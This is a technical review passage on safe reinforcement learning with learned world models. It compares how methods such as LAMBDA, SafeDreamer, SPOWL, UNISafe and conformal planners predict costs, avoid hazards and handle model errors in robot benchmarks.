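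In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), As, Usmanova and colleagues introduced LAMBDA (Lagrangian model-based agent). They warn that an agent that exploits its model's inaccuracies can take unsafe actions. Like Liu and colleagues' planner, LAMBDA looks for the worst outcome that any of several models predicts.

Training several large image-based world models separately would take a lot of computing power and memory. LAMBDA trains one model and tracks how its weights move during training. A method called SWAG fits a bell curve to these weights and draws new sets of weights from it, each of which gives a slightly different world model. In every update, LAMBDA draws five models and runs the policy for 15 imagined steps in each. It keeps the highest reward estimate and the highest cost estimate, which can come from different models. The policy therefore aims to

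maximise (the highest Ĵ among the models) subject to (the highest Ĵ_c among the models) ≤ C.

The optimistic reward estimate encourages the agent to explore, the opposite effect of MOPO's penalty. If the five estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest is 1.16 too high on average. This overestimate is acceptable in LAMBDA because the agent will collect new data that corrects it.

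For cost, the same bias adds caution, but only if at least one of the five models predicts the hazard. If each model independently has a 20% chance of predicting a collision, the chance that at least one does is 67%, but this falls to 10% if each has a 2% chance. SWAG's draws also come from a single training run, so they may share more errors than separately trained networks would. LAMBDA varies the learning rate in cycles to spread the draws out.

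The cost head is a classifier that labels each step safe or unsafe. As the agent becomes safer, unsafe steps become rarer in its data, so LAMBDA gives them more weight in training, which also makes the head more pessimistic. In the earlier example of collisions that look like near misses, counting unsafe steps ten times as much would raise the best prediction from 3% to 24%.

### LAMBDA's results

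As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which simulated robots move among hazards. The robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box, and the cost limit is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. LAMBDA trained for one or two million steps, depending on the task. The last column shows the average cost per training step, multiplied by 1,000 to give the cost per episode.

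| Task | Return | Final cost (limit 25) | Average cost per 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.8 | 11.2 | 34 |
| PointGoal2 (more obstacles) | 13.3 | 9.1 | 43 |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 36 |
| PointButton1 | 5.4 | 21.7 | 38 |
| PointPush1 | 0.3 | 21.4 | 17 |
| DoggoGoal1 (four legs) | 5.9 | 11.4 | 46 |

LAMBDA met the limit on all six tasks. None of the three model-free methods in the comparison did, although they had at least five times as much experience. CPO earned more than LAMBDA on three tasks but broke the limit on every one. LAMBDA failed to learn PointPush1, where the box hides the goal while the robot is pushing. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

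The agent met the cost limit only at the end of training. On five of the six tasks, its average cost during training was above 25 per 1,000 steps, so the pessimistic estimate did not prevent violations while the agent was learning. The LAMBDA paper describes safety during training as an open question.

The LAMBDA paper also compares LAMBDA with a version that averages over the five sampled models. LAMBDA generally found safer policies that earned more reward, and the averaging version failed to learn PointButton1. But the comparison changes the reward and cost estimates together, so it can't show how much the pessimistic cost estimate contributed. The paper doesn't compare predicted cost with real cost either.

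### Safe SLAC: a cost head that never scores the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses a cost head only to help shape the latent state, so that it contains information relevant to safety. Its agent, Safe SLAC, trains a world model to predict images, rewards and costs, but generates no imagined rollouts for the policy. The policy and critics learn from recorded sequences with their real rewards and costs.

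The policy therefore can't exploit the cost head's predictions, but it can still exploit errors in the cost critic. Hogewind and colleagues found that when they also used the critic's estimates to set the Lagrange multiplier, the estimates were too biased for the agent to learn safe policies. Standard corrections for biased critics didn't help, so they set the multiplier from the real cost of each training episode instead. They attribute the bias to the robot's limited view, the use of old data and the critic's reliance on its own next-step estimates. They don't say whether the critic overestimated or underestimated the cost.

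With the same cost limit of 25, Safe SLAC learned a safe policy on nearly every task. On the four-legged robot, it slightly exceeded the limit until Hogewind and colleagues tripled the multiplier's learning rate. On PointGoal2, it needed about 40% more experience to match LAMBDA's reward, but then kept improving. Hogewind and colleagues argue that LAMBDA is too pessimistic to use its whole cost allowance. LAMBDA's final cost of 9.1 on PointGoal2 is consistent with this, but on three other tasks it used more than 85% of the allowance.

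### SafeDreamer's three variants

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) aimed for almost no cost, setting a limit of 2 per episode on the image-based tasks. They built on DreamerV3, a later and more stable version of Dreamer than the one behind LAMBDA. The cost head trains alongside the reward head. The training loss weights the errors in the predicted image, reward and cost equally and adds Dreamer's usual terms for keeping the latent state predictable. A cost critic estimates the cost after the imagined rollout ends.

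Huang and colleagues tested three ways of using these predictions:

- OSRP (online safety-reward planning) uses the constrained cross-entropy method to search for a plan before every action. It filters plans by the cost head's predictions and ranks the remaining ones by predicted reward.
- OSRP-Lag applies the same filter but then subtracts a multiple of the estimated long-term cost from each remaining plan's reward. That estimate includes the cost critic, and the real cost of each episode sets the multiplier.
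- BSRP-Lag (background safety-reward planning) trains a policy in 15-step imagined rollouts, so the agent can act without searching. Its multiplier follows the imagined cost.

An error in the cost critic affects each variant differently. In OSRP it can't affect the choice of plan, because the filter doesn't use the critic. In OSRP-Lag the critic can change the ranking, but can't admit a plan that the filter has rejected. The multiplier also never exceeds 0.1, so an estimated cost of 10 lowers a plan's score by at most 1. In BSRP-Lag the critic helps train the policy and set the multiplier, so an underestimate weakens both.

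### Scaling 15 steps to a whole episode

The planner sees only 15 steps ahead, while the cost limit covers a whole episode. A cost critic could estimate the rest, but Huang and colleagues wanted to keep the critic's errors out of the filter. They assume instead that cost continues at the same average rate. For a plan of H steps and an episode of L steps, the filter requires

(L / H) × (the total predicted cost over H steps) < C.

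With L = 1,000, H = 15 and C = 2, a plan passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03, ignoring the slight discount. A single predicted collision counts as 67, so the filter rejects almost any plan with a detected risk. A dangerous plan passes only if its predicted cost is close to zero at every step, which should leave the planner fewer missed hazards to exploit.

It also causes more false alarms. If the cost head predicts a cost of 0.002 per step in a safe place, every plan there reaches the limit of 2. Huang and colleagues chose 2 instead of 0 because prediction errors can give even a safe state a small positive predicted cost, so with a limit of zero the filter might reject every plan.

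The scaling treats the next 15 steps as typical of the whole episode, so even a certain collision at step 16 adds nothing to the predicted cost. Replanning after every action usually solves this, because the hazard soon comes within range. But if a robot needs 20 steps to stop and is heading for a shelf 18 steps away, its plan passes the filter, and by the time the shelf appears in a plan it is too late to brake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and introduced OSRP-Lag to address it. The cost critic can make the robot prefer a slower plan earlier on, if the critic has learned about such collisions.

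### Costs on the vision tasks

Huang and colleagues compared the agents on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Each agent trained for two million steps, with five runs per experiment. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which optimizes only reward, while keeping its cost close to zero.

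Safe SLAC's cost did not fall below a certain level. Huang and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in its world model, but did not test that explanation. Since Safe SLAC's policy doesn't train on predicted costs, such inaccuracies could affect it only through the latent state. Another possible cause is the cost limit, which Huang and colleagues lowered from 25 to 2 for both Safe SLAC and LAMBDA while leaving most of the two methods' other settings unchanged. Hogewind and colleagues had already found that Safe SLAC's results depend on how quickly its multiplier adapts. The 94.3% figure also combines the effects of SafeDreamer's newer world model and its treatment of cost.

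No variant was best on every task. OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag on PointButton1, where obstacles move, perhaps because it could react to them by replanning. On PointPush1, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly, a strategy the online planners rarely discovered.

A planner with access to the true simulator still struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, so its violations can't have come from a faulty cost head or dynamics model. It used the constrained cross-entropy method to search 15 steps ahead, and Huang and colleagues attribute the violations to this short horizon and the lack of a cost critic. However, OSRP's filter doesn't use a cost critic either. The planner also sampled only 150 plans per round, compared with OSRP's 500, so a weaker search may be part of the explanation.

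### What made the cost fall

When Huang and colleagues removed the image-reconstruction loss on PointGoal1, the cost stopped decreasing and the reward rose more slowly. On PointGoal2, agents with a larger random part of the latent state reduced cost more. Both results suggest that the cost head is useful only if the latent state retains small visual details, such as the edge of a hazard zone. But this is an inference, because the experiments measured the agents' real cost and not the cost head's accuracy.

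Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost head's loss also seemed to help. Huang and colleagues suggest that this compensates for how rare these steps are. The extra weight may also have helped by making the head more pessimistic, as in the example of near misses. The cost critic handles rare costs differently, by compressing large values with a logarithm and predicting a probability for each of a set of cost levels instead of a single number.

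In BSRP-Lag, Huang and colleagues tightened the constraint further by comparing the limit with the sum, rather than the average, of the predicted cost returns over the 15 imagined steps, which makes it up to 15 times as strict. They report that this brought the real cost closer to zero. Some of SafeDreamer's safety therefore comes from a large margin, which can hide a considerable error in the predicted cost.

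### Near-zero cost and the accuracy of the cost head

SafeDreamer's results are good evidence that an agent can limit the problem of missed hazards if it keeps collecting data. BSRP-Lag optimises its policy against the cost head throughout training. If this had kept leading the policy into hazards that the cost head missed, the real cost would have stayed high. Each violation adds an example to the training data, and the cost head can then learn from it.

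The cost head could still be wrong in places that the final policy avoids. A warehouse robot that always uses the main aisle can have a perfect safety record even if its cost head fails to predict a cost for oil in the side aisles. If someone moves the goal or improves the planner's search, the robot may start using those aisles. The low real cost would not have revealed the error, because it was measured only in situations that the policy already visits.

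Low cost doesn't prove that the predictions are accurate on the chosen path either. In CA-MAMBA, which uses SafeDreamer's cost-prediction method, imagined cost was about a third below real cost in two of the settings that Shmueli and Shperberg measured. If SafeDreamer had the same relative error, an imagined cost of 2 would correspond to a real cost of 3, which would still look close to zero beside an agent with a cost of 25.

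Some of the tasks also give the agent little reason to take risks. On a car-racing task like CAP's, DreamerV3 had a return of 775 and a cost of 580, while SafeDreamer had a return of 763 and a cost of 0.04. Avoiding skids reduced the return by less than 2%, so the agent would have gained little extra reward from a missed hazard. Safety came with a larger reduction in return on a Safety-Gymnasium racing task with barriers to avoid, where SafeDreamer's return was 21% lower than DreamerV3's and its cost was 0.43 compared with 56.

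SafeDreamer does not report predicted cost alongside real cost, even in its appendix. The appendix shows predicted video up to 45 steps ahead, in which the robot steers around obstacles much as it does in the real recordings. Realistic video suggests that the dynamics model is good, but it doesn't test whether the cost head detects collisions. A direct test would run both the plans that the filter accepted and those it rejected in the simulator, starting from the same states, and count the missed hazards and false alarms.

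### SPOWL: comparing a plan with the policy's own cost

In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) looked more closely at how cost estimates change during training. Their agent, SPOWL, builds on TD-MPC2, plans three steps ahead, and works with sensor readings instead of images. They first gave it a fixed cost limit and compared two ways of predicting a plan's cost.

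One estimate added only the predicted costs of the next three steps, much like SafeDreamer's. Early in training this estimate was too low, which Latyshev and colleagues attribute to the shortage of unsafe examples. The agent learned the task quickly but needed an extremely low cost limit to stay safe, because a limit of 1 over three steps would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. With a limit low enough for safety, the agent earned much less reward.

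The other estimate added the cost critic's prediction of all later costs. It started high because the early policy really was unsafe, so the filter rejected most plans and the agent explored little. Performance improved only once the estimates fell below the limit, and no fixed limit worked well throughout training.

SPOWL therefore takes its limit from its policy, which it trains to keep the estimated cost low. It simulates several rollouts of the policy, averages their predicted rewards and costs, and keeps only plans that do at least as well as both averages. It then uses the critics to compare the first action of the resulting plan with the policy's action. The agent executes the planned action only if its estimated reward is at least as high and its estimated cost is no higher.

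This comparison cancels errors that affect both options equally. If the model underestimates every cost by 5, the ranking stays the same. An error that favours only the plan remains, and searching over many plans makes such an error more likely.

Latyshev and colleagues also varied how SPOWL combines the estimates of its five cost critics when it calculates training targets. Using the lowest estimate led to underestimated costs and dangerous violations, using the highest led to overestimated costs and worse policies, and using the average worked best. Because the experiment changed the estimate itself, it is unusually direct evidence that underestimating cost causes real violations. It doesn't show how much underestimation arises when nobody introduces it on purpose.

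The table shows six of the seven final comparisons, made after five million steps. TD-MPC2 ignores cost, so its reward indicates how much reward an agent could get by taking risks.

| Task | TD-MPC2: reward | SPOWL: reward | Cost | SafeDreamer: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 0 |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
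| PointButton1 | 33.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0 |

SafeDreamer had almost no cost on four tasks, but on two of them it also earned almost no reward. An agent that barely attempts the task can avoid hazards without an accurate cost head. SafeDreamer was also less safe than SPOWL on PointGoal1 and PointPush1. The comparison may be unfair to SafeDreamer, whose main results are on images. When Huang and colleagues tested it with sensor readings, it did better than the other methods on both reward and cost.

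SPOWL's cost was highest on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, where TD-MPC2's reward was at least twice SPOWL's. This would be expected if missed hazards matter more when taking risks brings more reward, but these tasks also have more obstacles or moving obstacles, which could also explain the higher cost. Both agents learned to be safe partly by having accidents during training, when SafeDreamer's average cost on the six tasks ranged from 7 to 26 per 1,000 steps and SPOWL's from 10 to 29.

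SPOWL's results disagree with SafeDreamer's on whether a world model should reconstruct its observations. SPOWL's model has no decoder, and adding one reduced the reward without improving safety. The difference may arise because sensor readings already list the distances to nearby objects, whereas a model that learns from images has to find the hazards first.

### Cost heads on imagined states

CA-MAMBA keeps SafeDreamer's cost head but sets its multiplier from real cost, as Safe SLAC does. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that this makes it less sensitive to errors in the scale of predicted costs. CA-MAMBA rescales its cost estimates to a standard spread before each policy update, so halving every predicted cost would leave the update unchanged once the critic had adjusted. In BSRP-Lag, which sets the multiplier from imagined cost, the same error would let the real cost rise to twice the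 limit.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the approach to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It trains them inside a learned video predictor, using separate estimates of reward and cost and a Lagrange multiplier. The predictor generates video in short chunks and continues from its own output, so errors build up. To limit this, *SafeDojo* trains the predictor to tolerate imperfect frames.

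A cost head that works on real frames can still fail on imagined ones. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) measured this for a head that estimates how many video frames away a goal is. A planner then tries to minimise that estimate. This is a planning cost, not a safety cost, but like Dreamer's reward head and SafeDreamer's cost head, the head is trained on real images and then applied to imagined states.

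With one world model, the head's average error rose only from 12.5 frames on real states to 12.9 on imagined ones. With another, whose one-step prediction error was about 3.5 times as large, it rose from 10.4 to 18.0. Training the head on both real and imagined states reduced that increase from 74% to 11%. Talvitie's reward model improved similarly. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* generated its imagined states by replaying recorded actions, so the head's training doesn't cover states that only a new plan would reach.

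## Failure classifiers and learned barriers in latent world models (2025–2026)

Cost limits like those in LAMBDA and SafeDreamer suit failures that a robot can survive a few times. They suit a spill or a collapsed tower less well, because the robot must avoid these altogether, and its last chance to do so may come well before anything looks wrong. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced the latent safety filter for such cases in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The filter monitors a separate task policy, or a person steering the robot by remote control, and replaces an action when the robot is about to lose its last chance to avoid failure.

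### How a latent safety filter works

One of the tasks is to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A failure classifier, ℓ(z), gives each latent state z a positive score if it is safe and a negative score if it is a failure. It learns from labelled camera images, such as images of sweets on the table. But if the robot has yanked the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though none has fallen yet. The filter therefore also learns a safety value,

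V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), the highest V(z′) that any action can reach },

where z′ is the next latent state that the dynamics model predicts. V(z) is the lowest classifier score that the robot will meet from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid a failure.

The agent learns the safety value V by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, which start from recorded observations. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues stopped each rollout after 25 steps to keep it from drifting too far from the data. The same training produces a fallback policy, which always takes the action with the highest predicted safety value. The fallback policy takes over from the task policy whenever the value is not positive.

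Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy that imitates demonstrations. They also point out that the robot can only try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

### How one invented escape makes many states look safe

The filter optimises predicted safety, with no reward term that could favour a dangerous shortcut. Its optimiser can still select actions whose safety the model overestimates.

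Suppose the warehouse robot is sliding on oil towards a shelf ten steps away. Whichever of its three steering commands it uses, it passes through the same ten states and crashes, so the true safety value is negative in all ten. Now suppose the model wrongly predicts that one command at the last step takes the robot into a clear aisle. The maximum in the formula selects that command, so the last state and the nine before it all get positive values. If each of the 30 predictions (three commands in each of ten states) had an independent 2% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one would be 45%.

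The opposite error, wrongly predicting a crash for one command, does much less damage because the maximum comes from another command if one is safe. Unbiased dynamics errors can therefore still make the safety value too high. The fallback policy then executes the escape that the model wrongly predicted, so a robot in danger relies on the model's worst prediction.

When the classifier misses a hazard, the error spreads in the same way. If ℓ gives a glass door a positive score, the door and every path to it look safe, unless the model predicts another failure beyond the door. A robot trying to avoid a shelf may steer into the door.

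Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of a world model wrongly predicting an escape from failure. They use a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The training data never showed the car entering a certain rectangular failure zone. When the car entered this zone in an imagined rollout, it vanished and reappeared in a safe place.

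They also measured how large the falsely safe region can become in a task where a car has to avoid a round obstacle. For this task, a conventional algorithm can calculate the true safety value on a grid. The world model learned from 1,000 careful drives that never hit the obstacle and 50 random ones. The latent safety filter classified 30% of the truly unsafe states as safe. The fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 63% of 181 difficult starting positions, in which the car was heading for the obstacle but could still avoid it.

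These errors are stronger evidence than a count of crashes because they remained after optimisation, in states where the ground truth is known. But they combine the effects of escapes that exist only in the world model, classifier errors and imperfect learning of V. Training with the same classifier on the true dynamics would show how much the false escapes contribute.

### Hazards that the camera cannot show

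The classifier can separate two situations only if they have different latent states. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when the latent states are the same. They used two robot-arm cooking tasks in which an ordinary colour camera misses the information needed to tell safe situations from unsafe ones.

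In one task, the arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and has to keep the wax below 72°C. The task policy leaves the pan there, so the filter has to intervene. Kim and colleagues trained one filter on colour images and another on colour and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 85%.

The colour-only filter often intervened well below the temperature limit, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate, so judging hot wax to be safe was not the main cause of its failures. On recorded trials, its world model predicted overheating that did not happen in 14.9% of cases and missed real overheating in only 1.8%, about the same as the model with infrared. In one example, it predicted overheating although the recorded actions lifted the pan. If the model rates lifting the pan and leaving it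 as equally dangerous, it gives the fallback policy no basis for choosing to lift it. This is a failure of the learned safety model but not model exploitation, because the optimiser did not find a dangerous action that the model rated as safe.

Kim and colleagues' remedy uses the infrared camera only in training, when the world model receives colour images but has to predict both colour and infrared ones. After this training, the colour-only robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It still could not judge the current temperature, and a colour image reduced uncertainty about safety no more than before. But the model had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax. Because the robot couldn't tell when to act, it tended to act early. The infrared brightness of the wax averaged 0.52 when it intervened, compared with 0.70 for the robot with an infrared camera. The limit was 0.75.

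The other task was to pour from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. The camera shows a spill clearly after it happens, but a full bottle looks the same as an empty one beforehand. Here the controller simulates the next 16 actions of the task policy and switches to a safe backup plan if the predicted chance of failure is too high.

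In 50 pours from a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for over half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened for only one sequence. Missing information doesn't fully explain such low predictions. Half of the bottles in the training data were full, so a model that knew only the pouring motion should have predicted a chance closer to 50% for a steep pour. One possible reason is that models of this type often predict a single next state, which here has to represent both a full and an empty bottle, and the classifier may score that state as safe.

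Kim and colleagues corrected the optimism by lowering the threshold for intervention. They set it with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose a threshold that new examples of the same kind rarely cross. They based it on the predictions for 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through about 12% of dangerous pours. The threshold was a 2% predicted chance of failure for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with touch. The table shows how often the robot poured in 50 new trials with each kind of bottle.

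| Sensors | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 14% | 18% |
| Colour camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both controllers came close to the target for full bottles, but the colour-only controller refused to pour from empty bottles almost as often as from full ones, so its safety came from refusing nearly everything. The threshold also depends on the same task policy proposing the pours in both sets of trials. A planner that searched for pours with a predicted risk below 2% would tend to find pours whose risk the model underestimates.

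### Missing from the latent state, or wrongly scored

If hot and warm wax produce the same latent state, more labels can't help the classifier separate them, and a stricter threshold can only flag both as dangerous. If their latent states differ but the classifier scores one wrongly, more labels or a heavier weight on missed failures can correct the mistake.

To tell these problems apart, Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoded images and estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety it removed. For the wax, colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images removed 80%. The classifier was 87% accurate on colour images, partly because most of the images were safe. Its average accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. For the rice, colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill had already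 happened, so the encoder represented spills well and the problem was predicting them.

An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement between networks may not help with the opaque bottle. The recordings already contained hundreds of pours, so the networks could all learn the same compromise between full and empty bottles, and the penalty would stay low despite the risk.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

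Invented escapes are a better target for such a penalty, because they tend to occur where data are missing. Seo and colleagues developed UNISafe, which counts an uncertain prediction as a failure in itself. If u is the uncertainty of the step that led to a state, and ε is a threshold, UNISafe replaces the classifier's score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. The second term is negative whenever u exceeds ε, so an escape through an unfamiliar prediction no longer raises the safety value. The fallback policy has to find a route that is both safe and familiar.

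The uncertainty measure has to cover the step, not just the state it leads to, because a wrong step can end in a familiar state, as it did when the imagined car jumped out of the failure zone. Seo and colleagues tested this on a car task whose training data contained no failures. A filter that measured only the familiarity of the predicted latent state recognised 56% of the unsafe states. Measuring the familiarity of the state and action together raised this to 87%, and UNISafe's own measure reached 95%.

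That measure comes from an ensemble of five or ten networks that predict the next latent state. It is the entropy, or spread, of their combined predictions minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This separates a lack of data from ordinary randomness, because the value is high when the networks confidently predict different outcomes and zero when they agree on a wide range of outcomes.

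Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε. For a robot that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues held out 30 recordings and took the 90th percentile of uncertainty across each recording's steps. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 values. If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 90% chance that uncertainty is at or below ε in at least 90% of its steps.

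This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but not missed hazards, because a dangerous prediction can also have an uncertainty below the threshold ε. In the car task without recorded failures, raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

On the task with the round obstacle, UNISafe reduced the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 30% to 5%. The fallback policy's success rate from difficult starting positions rose from 63% to 82%. Across all safe starting positions, its success rate was about the same with UNISafe (97%) as without it (98%), because most of them needed little skill. The car experiments used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the arena, which would usually be impossible for a robot that relies on images.

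A harder simulated task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results from 1,000 random starting positions. The last column shows how often the filter replaced the task policy's action.

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
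| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with largest predicted variance | 25% | 64% | 11% | 39% |
| Filter trained with COMBO's penalty | 41% | 47% | 12% | 55% |

UNISafe intervened five times as often as the ordinary filter, but the last two rows suggest that its safety also depended on which predictions it treated as unreliable. A version that used the largest predicted variance, much like MOPO's penalty, replaced as many actions as UNISafe but failed more often. The filter with COMBO's penalty replaced more than half of the actions and failed as often as no filter.

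A fifth of the attempts still failed with UNISafe. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the ensemble agrees, and that their guarantee covers the uncertainty threshold, not the whole filter. Like CAP's planner, the fallback policy can favour actions whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates. To catch some of these failures, Seo and colleagues propose stopping the robot when even the fallback action's uncertainty exceeds ε.

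### Conformal bounds when a planner chooses the data

A conformal threshold can limit missed failures if the held-out examples are failures, as in the rice task. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses such a threshold in a filter that avoids states resembling a user's image of an unwanted situation. The threshold guarantees that the similarity measure detects a chosen share of these failures. At run time, however, *AnySafe* applies the threshold to the learned safety value, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and assumes that errors in that value are small. Optimisation produces the safety value, so any escapes the world model invents would affect it even if the similarity measure were well calibrated.

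*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to a whole planned trajectory. Its planner, SLS², surrounds the planned path with a tube of possible latent states and requires the entire tube to be safe.

The tube's width depends on the model's errors. Let e be the difference between the real and predicted next latent states. A second network predicts a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how large the errors tend to be in each direction. The score

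r = eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e

measures the actual error relative to this prediction. Conformal prediction then finds a limit q that a new score exceeds with probability at most δ/T, where T is the number of steps and δ is the permitted chance of failure for the whole trajectory. For example, a 10% chance of failure over 20 steps allows 0.5% per step. This requires at least 199 calibration examples, since with fewer the limit is infinite.

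The planner calculates how far errors within this limit could push the robot off its path, allowing for the corrections a feedback controller would make. This gives a tube of possible trajectories around the plan. The planner accepts the plan only if the whole tube passes the failure classifier with a safety margin and stays inside a region that contains most of the recorded latent states. Conformal prediction also sets the classifier's margin.

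The theorem guarantees that the real latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. It has three main assumptions:

- The error scores during execution are exchangeable with the calibration scores, which means that the order in which they are drawn would not affect their joint probabilities.
- The error limits calculated along the planned path are wide enough for the states the robot actually visits.
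- The feedback controller works for every error within those limits, in a linear approximation of the dynamics.

Even then, the robot is not guaranteed to be safe with probability 1 − δ, because the classifier can miss a hazard inside a tube that contains every real latent state. The classifier's conformal margin provides a separate guarantee for unsafe images like those in its calibration set.

A planner can break the exchangeability assumption. Suppose that 1% of the calibration steps cross oil, and that the model's error exceeds the limit on all of those steps and no others. The limit then holds for 99% of steps, as guaranteed. But if the planner chooses the shortcut across the oil, the error exceeds the limit on every step of the crossing. The planner also favours narrow tubes because they leave more room to manoeuvre, so it may choose plans through places where the second network underestimates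 the error.

Nath and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes exchangeability. They support the assumption by calibrating on varied random rollouts and keeping plans inside the familiar region. Both measures should help, but a planner can still favour overrated steps within that region, so the guarantee won't necessarily hold for the plans it selects. Calibrating on the planner's own trajectories would come closer to exchangeability, though a new limit would also change which plans the planner selects.

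The simulation tests ran the planner from 35 random starting points and goals per task. The two-joint arm had to keep one joint within a range of angles, the gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows the percentage of runs that stayed safe.

| Planner | Two-joint arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 | 94 | 100 |
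| Same constraints, without the tube | 100 | 31 | 69 |
| Latent safety filter | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| No safety constraint | 0 | 0 | 54 |

The comparison with and without the tube is good evidence that allowing for model error improves safety. It doesn't show exploitation, because unbiased errors could also cause these violations, as they could in CAP's runs without a penalty. On the rope task, the latent safety filter was less safe than no filter (13 safe runs compared with 19), but with 35 runs this could be chance. Nath and colleagues attribute the filter's collisions to a safety value that failed to separate safe from unsafe states. Counting safe runs doesn't test whether the real errors stayed within the conformal limit as often as guaranteed. The hardware test used the planner without its safety constraints.

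### A direct test for exploitation

Few studies of learned safety constraints check whether the planner exploits its model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) checks this for predicted returns by comparing planners that search the same world models in different ways.

The task is to drive a simulated robot to a series of goals using a model trained only on recorded data. PointGoal1 has eight hazard zones. PointGoal2 has ten, plus ten vases that the robot must not touch. An episode ends at the first violation. A barrier network predicts the distance from the robot to the nearest violation, and the planner subtracts a safety margin ε from this distance. If the result is h, each planned step must satisfy

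h after the step ≥ 0.95 × h before the step.

A robot that is one metre outside the margin may therefore move at most five centimetres closer to it in one step.

Successive convexification replaces the learned functions with linear approximations around the current plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats this around the new plan. It follows the model's gradients, as the Adam planner did when it failed on Half Cheetah, so there was reason to suspect it would exploit the model's errors. Younger's main planner is a hybrid that starts from a plan found by sampling. Younger compared it with the cross-entropy method and MPPI, a sampling method that gives better plans more weight. Both had about as much computing time as the hybrid, enough for 65,536 candidate plans per round at a horizon of ten steps.

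For each executed plan, Younger measured the discounted return gap from that step onwards.

| Planning horizon | Range of average return gaps across planners |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.05–2.19 |
| 20 steps | 2.20–2.44 |
| 30 steps | 2.41–2.56 |

Every planner was too optimistic, by a large amount compared with the hybrid's average return of 1.30 per episode on the main PointGoal1 model. But the hybrid's gap was within the range of the sampling planners at 10 and 20 steps. At 30 steps it was 0.02 above that range, which was not a statistically significant difference. Younger found no evidence that the hybrid exploited the model more than sampling did. Without a sampled starting plan, successive convexification had the smallest gap at 10 steps and the largest at 20 and 30. Each horizon had its own world model, so the rise from row to row may not be due to the horizon.

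The test only compares planners with one another, so it can't rule out exploitation that they all share. Younger attributes the common gap to the value network, which is designed to estimate an above-average outcome from the recorded data. That would inflate the prediction for every plan, optimised or not. As with CAP, there is no comparison with unoptimised plans.

The test also leaves out many of the most dangerous plans. Younger used only steps that came at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, in order to measure nearly all of the later return. About two thirds of the violations happened within the first 300 steps, so almost all of the episodes with these early violations contributed nothing to the measured gap.

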